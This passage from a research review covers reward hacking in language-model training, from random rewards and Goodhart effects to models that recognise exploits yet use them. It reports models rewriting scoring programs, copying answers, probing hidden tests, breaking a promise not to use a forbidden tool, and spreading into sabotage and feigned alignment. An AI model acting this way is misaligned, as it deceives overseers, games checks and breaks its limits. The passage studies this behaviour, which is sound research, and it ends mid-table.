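The result is surprising because a random reward has a Youden's index of zero, and Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts drift in no particular direction at that value. Their own smaller Qwen model barely changed when the index was zero, and Lv and colleagues' Qwen model did not learn when they flipped the rewards for half the mathematics questions. Random rewards therefore don't reliably help even Qwen models.

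One explanation for improvement under uninformative rewards is that training strengthens a useful habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent during training, even with uninformative rewards. They conjecture that the rise is caused by *clipping*, a limit on how far one round of updates can change the probability of each piece of text.

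Clipping usually limits the change in a probability to 20 per cent, so a piece of text with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping stops it. Its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off only the downward pushes here, so common behaviour becomes more common on balance. This helps a model only if its common behaviour is already good.

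*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other explanations that later researchers have proposed. Chen and colleagues argue that the gains come from the model's current accuracy rather than from clipping, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to *contamination*, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems or their answers, so training only had to bring out what it had memorised.

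Mao and colleagues tested these ideas with OLMo-2, a model whose developers released copies saved at many points during its training. They wrote new arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, and some copies still improved when trained with random rewards. Contamination therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

One experiment tested the explanation based on current accuracy by comparing a copy of the learner from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a smaller collection of higher-quality text. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was identical. The later copy gained more regardless of which copy had written the answers, so something about the learner itself made the difference.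 When the earlier copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23 per cent. The instruction made the model produce the kind of behaviour that training could then strengthen, though it gave the model no mathematics to learn from.

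Mao and colleagues call their own explanation *reachability*, which is how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. They trained copies of OLMo-2 from different stages, with these average gains on the arithmetic problems:

| Copy of OLMo-2 | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
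| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens later | not given here | 26.8 points |

The copy at the end of pretraining solved only 2.5 per cent of the problems before this training, which was little indication of how much it could gain from correct rewards. Two other copies both started at 3.5 per cent, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. Two models can therefore score the same on a test and still differ greatly in what a little training would bring out.

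Reachability describes this pattern more than it explains it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism and that the model may be learning to produce answers more reliably without understanding anything new. Reachability is also compatible with the explanation from prior habit, because a useful habit could be one reason good performance is easy to reach.

The results for random rewards also vary widely. The average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Since the model started at 13.5 per cent, the other four must have averaged close to that starting score. Across twelve copies from this later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10.

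Training with uninformative rewards can sometimes lead a model to use a concept it already has, but nothing in the training directs the model toward that concept. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, provided that no decision during training depends on the correct answers. Choosing the best of several runs does depend on them, so a developer who has only the proxy cannot do it.

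## What happens when the proxy is optimised

Reinforcement learning on a proxy searches for high scores, and high scores tend to contain large positive errors. Suppose each program has a target value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A program that scores 4 has an expected target value of only 2, because on average half of its score is error.

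The search is still worthwhile here. The highest-scoring of 1,000 such programs scores about 4.6 on average, so its expected target value is about 2.3. Selecting directly on V would give a target value of about 3.2. Larger errors reduce the expected target value further. If X has a variance of 4, a score of 4 implies an expected target value of 0.8.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions in 2018:

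- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as in the example above.
- *Extremal*: a relation that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Programs with more comments may tend to be better, but a program that is nearly all comments is not.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the target go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the target. Copying the layout of an expert's code does not make a program correct.
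- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the measure, such as a contractor who earns a fee for each passed test and writes code only for the tests.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much a search gains depends on how common very large errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, while V is still normal. The chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 100, while the chance of a target value above 10 is less than 1 in 10²³. Nearly all very high scores are therefore due to error. The expected target value is about 0.2 among programs that score above 10, and about 0.02 among those that score above 100.

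Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, the expected target value among cases with proxy scores above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. This holds if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If an independent error has a light enough tail, as with the normal distribution, the expected target value instead grows without limit, provided that the target has no upper limit.

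Independence is essential to the optimistic result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right for any case whose target value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 inside it. Almost all very high scores then come from inside that range, so the expected target value never climbs far. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because high scores still favour the top of the range.)

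Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is usually based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. Suppose the starting model's chance of producing an output with a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The divergence is about 0.15 when t is 1,000, and about 0.0003 when t is a million. Performance on the target barely improves, because the model hardly ever behaves differently.

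Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that one of the models scored very highly. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Heavy tails could therefore make training on human ratings go wrong in theory, but they are probably not the usual cause.

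### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only some of them. In its illustration, the designers of an online platform value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

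In the model, more of any attribute is better, but all attributes draw on the same limited resources. The robot raises the proxy as high as those resources allow. If it settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy measures.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y. The designer values x + y, but the proxy measures only x. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A robot that optimises the proxy instead raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0. If both attributes start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

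Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If y could fall to −10 in Neth's example, x would rise only to about 4.32, and the total would be −5.7. Their theorem requires that, for any given level of value, the states that meet the resource limit and reach that level form a closed and bounded set when the attributes' minimum values are ignored. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of value, optimisation ends below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

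Neth objects that this condition is too weak because omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far. For example, if x and y both start at 2, y cannot go below zero, so the robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong because it excludes any designer for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail such designers too.

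He proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than at the start. It holds if both attributes start at 3, but not if they start at 2.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but people can judge whether it holds in a particular case. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether publishing enough papers could make up for all of them being insignificant. Neither theory predicts how soon the harm begins, because both describe only where optimisation ends. Stopping early may still leave the designer better off.

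### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies are safe whatever path the optimisation takes. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another policy. If a proxy is not hackable, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or hackable. If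 the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5, and always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. The true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the learner has only a finite list of policies, other safe proxies usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects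 this finite-list result by excluding lists whose policies fall on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

Language models sample their outputs, so the negative result applies to them. But unhackability is a demanding standard, since a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never move between them. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for essentially any imperfect proxy, but it does not show how often optimisation does harm.

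### Small average errors and large losses

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied whether a sufficiently accurate proxy is safe to optimise, using rewards learned from data. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees that optimising the learned reward produces a near-optimal policy. But for any error level above zero, there are realistic distributions where a learned reward meets that level and optimising it still produces a poor policy. This can happen because the error is averaged over the data, while optimisation can move the learner to situations that the data hardly covered.

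*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple case of this kind, and the following numbers fit it. An agent waits in a starting state, and each attempt to leave succeeds 1 per cent of the time. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches an intermediate stage worth −1 point. From there it can go on to a goal worth 20 points and return to the start, or stay where it is. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

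Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 point for the intermediate stage, because that stage leads to the goal. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for the round trip. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the intermediate stage and loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. Yet in data from an agent that follows the intended policy, the proxy's average error is only about 0.02 points per step, because the agent spends one step in 102 at that stage. Van Roy reports a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People had compared clips of play and naturally preferred those in which the player approached a key. An agent trained on those comparisons climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stalled at the top.

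*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated on ordinary behaviour, meaning the behaviour of a reference policy such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a proxy can rank some pairs of policies wrongly and still lead to an improvement.

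Correlation does provide a guarantee for mild optimisation. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. A standard inequality then gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. For a policy that keeps only the best-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose ρ is 0.7 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Keeping the better half raises the average proxy score by 0.80, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.12. Keeping the best tenth raises the proxy score by 1.75, but the lower bound is then negative and the guarantee is gone. The true reward may well still rise, as it does in the opening example, but the correlation no longer ensures it.

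### True and proxy reward during training

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies on smaller reward models that imitated it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score for it first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from a dependence between error and quality, meaning that the outputs the smaller models overrate most also tend to be bad.

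Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, includes newer cases. In one, language models had to find the rule behind logic problems, but the checker tested only their predicted labels. The models began to list labels instead of finding rules. The true and proxy rewards began to diverge at about step 250 of training, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In another, a model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The proxy reward went on climbing, but after some 260 steps only 48 per cent of the rewards were accurate, down from about 80 per cent.

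Training against a flawed proxy can make a model's outputs collapse almost completely. One language model used as a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But a flawed proxy does not always cause harm. In Zhang's experiment with the leaky MBPP tests, the faults raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps.

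### Checkers with planted errors

These cases differ in many ways, so we cannot tell from them which kinds of error cause the harm. Egashira and colleagues introduced one error at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. Their tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which the checker could compute the right answer. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four answers per question. Before training, the models solved roughly a fifth of the problems. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

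| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
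| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Wrongly rejecting answers in one format did little lasting harm, because the models learned to use another. A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

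Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When answers containing "Certainly" were rewarded, Qwen learned to begin with that word and usually still worked out the sum correctly. Once all four answers to a question contained the word, they earned the same reward, so comparing them no longer favoured correct arithmetic. Accuracy therefore plateaued. Even the 64.3 per cent overstates what training added, since the untrained model scored 53.3 per cent when sampled at a lower temperature.

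When the model used "python", it wrote Python code for the sum, which nobody ran, and then made up an output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. At the start of training, an ordinary answer earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer with "python" always earned 1. Training therefore strongly favoured answers with "python", and the ordinary answers disappeared, along with the correct working in them.

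Egashira and colleagues infer that the outcome depends on two things. One is how often the model uses the trigger before training. The other is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, which measures whether answers that contain it are better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. They calculate this from correct verdicts, so it is positive if the trigger tends to accompany right answers. To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

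| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | to repeat the instructions |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | to use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | to solve the sum without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | to use the phrase in correct working |

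A trigger that accompanies bad answers leads to collapse if it is common and tends to die out if it is rare. A trigger that accompanies good answers tends to spread with them, even if it starts out rare, and accuracy plateaus. The rule is plausible, but it rests on one run per phrase with one model, and every phrase had an initial frequency between 5 and 15 per cent.

The effect of "python" also depended on how reliably it worked. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing it only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on correct verdicts, so making the trigger less reliable does not change it. A more likely explanation is that, at 50 per cent, a wrong answer with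 "python" earns only 0.5 on average, so ordinary answers earn more once the model gets over half of them right. At 80 per cent, the model has to get over 80 per cent of them right. This would fit the Qwen run at that setting, which began to collapse and recovered after about 100 steps.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that it does. The most direct evidence is another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. They halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. Training ended worse with the new checker, especially for OLMo, even though the checker made fewer mistakes at the start and its error rate alone would have predicted a better result. This was probably because the checker now pushed answers consistently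 in one direction.

Several results do not fit a simple ranking of structure above rate:

- Random errors on 30 per cent of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse instead of merely slowing its learning.
- In the table above, OLMo lost 13.5 points to random rejections and only 0.5 to systematic ones.
- When the answer key contained a model's own typical mistakes, which are systematic, the harm rose steadily with their number. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong answers and by 9.8 with 100 per cent.
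- In one comparison of judges, those with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less made a model worse than it was before training, and those with 92 per cent or more improved it.
- Random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In Gupta and Joshi's more careful version, the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, and their rate determines how much harm they do within it. This is consistent with the results for wrong answer keys, because a model cannot change which questions have them. It can also be reconciled with the results for the leaky MBPP tests, whose errors were systematic but which the model did not learn to exploit. Explaining the Llama and Qwen-Math results also requires considering what the model could do before training.

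The claim that exploitable errors are the dangerous ones also risks circularity, because researchers often find out whether an error is exploitable by seeing whether the learner exploits it. The claim is useful only if developers can recognise exploitable errors before training. Egashira and colleagues' rule is a first attempt, but it requires knowing the trigger and having correct verdicts. Other results suggest that prediction will be hard. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

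Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the learner. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that had ruined the other two models worked almost as well as a perfect one. But accepting nearly correct answers, which had only held the other models back, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances they tried. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far these patterns extend to other learners.

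## Models that know the task and still exploit the score

A model that earns rewards for wrong programs may not have learned the target concept, or it may have learned it and still exploit the proxy. For example, the Qwen model that learned to write "python" and make up an output may never have distinguished correct answers from accepted ones. To tell these cases apart, we have to measure what a model has learned separately from what it submits.

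### Learning to predict the tests

Beigi and colleagues made both measurements while a model was learning to hack. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model for programming, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. These tests were incomplete and had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The model saw the problems but not the tests. The researchers measured the true pass rate with a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

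The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 per cent of the model's programs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the weak tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether some mechanism would let it pass without solving the task. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 5. The model's scores crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting test results, and step 103 for explaining how to exploit the tests. Sustained hacking, at a rate of at least 25 per cent, began only at about step 164.

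The judges scored how clearly the model assessed a program, not whether the assessment was right, so this order does not show that the model could recognise wrong programs by step 27. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 per cent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged 11 per cent as wrong. The share acknowledged as wrong rose to 34 per cent at step 80, 52 per cent at step 140 and 74 per cent at step 200. These figures are better evidence that knowledge came before frequent hacking, since the model recognised about half of the hacks by step 140. In one sorting problem, it first wrote an honest solution, then wrote a program that fooled the comparison with the expected answer and described that program as correct. By step 140, it stated that such a program did not sort anything but would pass the tests, and that it would submit it.

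The judges seem reliable at scoring the answers. In an audit, they agreed with each other on 94 per cent of the answers and with human readers on 92 per cent, but the audit checked only this agreement. The questions mentioned a limited evaluator and asked for a way past it, so a high score shows what the model could work out when prompted. About a third of the exploit mechanisms it could identify this way were missing from its own reasoning during training.

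Even so, the answers gave information about later hacking that the model's current behaviour did not. Beigi and colleagues calculated a combined score, the share of hacks on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. Copies of the model that had a high combined score but hacked less than 5 per cent of the time were hacking 37 per cent of the time on average twenty steps later. Copies with a low combined score that were already hacking 15 to 30 per cent of the time reached only 25 per cent.

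In other models, the ability to explain a hack did not always match the tendency to use it. An instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest combined score of the models compared, at 0.82, but it hacked 48 per cent of the time, less often than the other instruction-trained models.

### Changing the reward

At about step 180, when the Qwen model was hacking 40 per cent of the time, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and changed the reward without telling the model. When they closed two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting the remaining one. After another 60 steps, 49 to 61 per cent of programs exploited it, depending on which weakness was left. The model's ability to explain that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before the model began to exploit it more often.

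The researchers rewarded another copy of the model for its results on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and later to 3 per cent. But its combined score stayed at about 0.73, so it could still explain the hacks it had stopped using. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

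The quick return of hacking fits the view that correct rewards had suppressed it without removing the knowledge behind it. A simpler explanation is that the model still hacked 3 per cent of the time, so training could reinforce hacking immediately, whereas a new model would first have to produce a successful hack. A copy trained on random rewards did lose the ability, and its combined score fell towards 0.15 over 70 steps.

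To test whether the model used this knowledge, the researchers found a direction in its hidden states for each of the three abilities and removed all three. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed comparison directions. Accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent, so the model could still write many correct programs, although those tasks may have been easier than the training problems. More programs now failed even the weak tests, so removing the directions did not simply turn hacks into correct programs. The model was using whatever the directions represent to satisfy the tests.

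### Cheating that models can recognise

Beigi and colleagues planted the weaknesses in their tests, but released models also exploit accidental weaknesses in scoring systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 copied answers that a scoring program had already computed, or altered the program to always give full marks. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, detected such behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

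METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans for cheating fitted the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hacks did fit. o3 gave these answers after the fact, so they show that it could make the judgement, but not that it had done so before acting.

Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task METR tried. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR notes that it may have recognized the story as false. METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

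In a small reproduction of METR's result, BlueDot found that reminding o3 to train a new model, rather than copy the reference one, had no effect on its cheating. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification did reduce the cheating. If that difference holds up in larger tests, o3 responded more to the threat of losing its score than to a clearer statement of the task.

Newer models behave similarly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on prediction tasks with shortcuts hidden in the data. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up that source's past results instead of predicting new ones, which raised its public score but failed on new sources. The agents could also solve the prediction tasks honestly. Another task contained only random data, so the honest response was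 to report that there was nothing to find.

Two language models judged 57.1 per cent of the runs to be reward hacking. In the runs where both judges found hacking, another model looked for signs that the agent had recognised the problem. It found them in at least 88 per cent of these runs for six of the agents, and in about half for the seventh, Kimi K2.5. The awareness figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. The hacking judgements are better supported, because the judges could compare each agent's public score with its score on data the agent had never seen.

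Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. The effect varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more often with the rule. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

Cheating on this scale makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. Some of the model's intermediate submissions, for example, included code designed to reveal hidden tests. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

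| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding cheated attempts removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

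### When hacking spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learns to cheat in training can also begin to misbehave where cheating brings no reward. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it continued to misbehave on longer tasks with tools.

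In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. As in Betley's control experiment with the security class, the actions in training were the same, but the model had less reason to treat them as those of a bad character. Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking spreads because models learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. That alone does not explain why permission helped, because a model with permission to cheat can make the same distinction. Later work cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that permission can still leave undesirable behaviour.

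Beigi and colleagues looked for the same kind of spread by giving copies of their model Betley's questions, which have nothing to do with tests or code. The combined score for recognising and explaining hacks accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in how often the copies gave misaligned answers, and it rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. This is weak evidence that the ability to explain hacks leads to broader misbehaviour, because many things change during training and some change before others without causing them.

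A model can also extend its hacking to new flaws. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents without ever being rewarded for it. A collection of separately rewarded tricks cannot explain this behaviour, which followed from what the model had learned about the reward models' preferences. Marks and colleagues deliberately built the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that a model can have the goal of satisfying those preferences, but not how often such a goal arises in ordinary training.

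### A goal, a habit or a reading of the task

There are at least three possible explanations when a model exploits a score while recognising that the result is wrong. It may have a goal of scoring well. It may habitually use tricks that worked in training when it is in similar settings. Or it may have concluded that the person who set the task really wants a high score in this setting.

Much of the evidence fits more than one of these explanations. Beigi's model may have moved to the remaining weakness in pursuit of reward, but training would also have strengthened whichever habit still earned reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that models cheat deliberately, because they acknowledge a game's rules before breaking them, and because a model that cheats once in a session nearly always cheats again. The acknowledgement is evidence that the models know the rules, but a habit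 would also produce the repetition.

There is some direct evidence that the habit of exploiting the score is tied to context. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and code. Training raised the rate at which the models exploited flawed tasks by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them before training. How far the habit spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking spread from some coding problems to others much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models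 than in Qwen 3 models.

The third explanation is plausible for tasks where an agent is told to raise a number as high as it can. It would explain the cases where o3 said that its hacks were what the user intended, and the large effect of an explicit rule on GPT-5.4. It does much less to explain why a model would continue after a clear instruction to stop. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gave models an instruction and a hint that the grader would reward something else. A late training copy of o3 sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. It also did so after being warned that people would review its reasoning, a warning it often dismissed as a bluff. The released version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less often.

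Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to distinguish trying to score well from trying to do what developers want. They used copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. They trained another version on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave each model a coding task that it could finish only by using a forbidden tool, which it had promised a supervisor not to use.

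A copy of the model from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. If it had been following the leaders, it would have broken its promise more often in the second case. An early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. During training, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it believed the grader would reward.

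A fixed habit of cheating on tests cannot easily explain this, and it explains a second set of results even less well. Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The late copies increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or leaders, while their preferences between the other parties changed little. Training that rewards hacking had a similar effect. In GPT-OSS-120B, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so hacking may have remained closer to a narrow habit in that model.

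The method may be biased towards the grader, though. When the researchers tested it on models trained to please a known party, it correctly identified those that favoured the grader or OpenAI's leaders. For the model trained to please users, it was slightly wrong on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. Nearly all of the tasks involved code, so the results don't show whether o3 would look for a grader's preferences in settings unlike its training.

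To separate all three explanations, researchers would have to vary independently what the grader rewards, what the user wants and how closely the task resembles the model's training. For a model that can solve each task honestly and recognise the exploit as unwanted, the explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Goal of scoring well | Context-bound habit | Reading of what the task-setter wants |
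|---|---|---|---|
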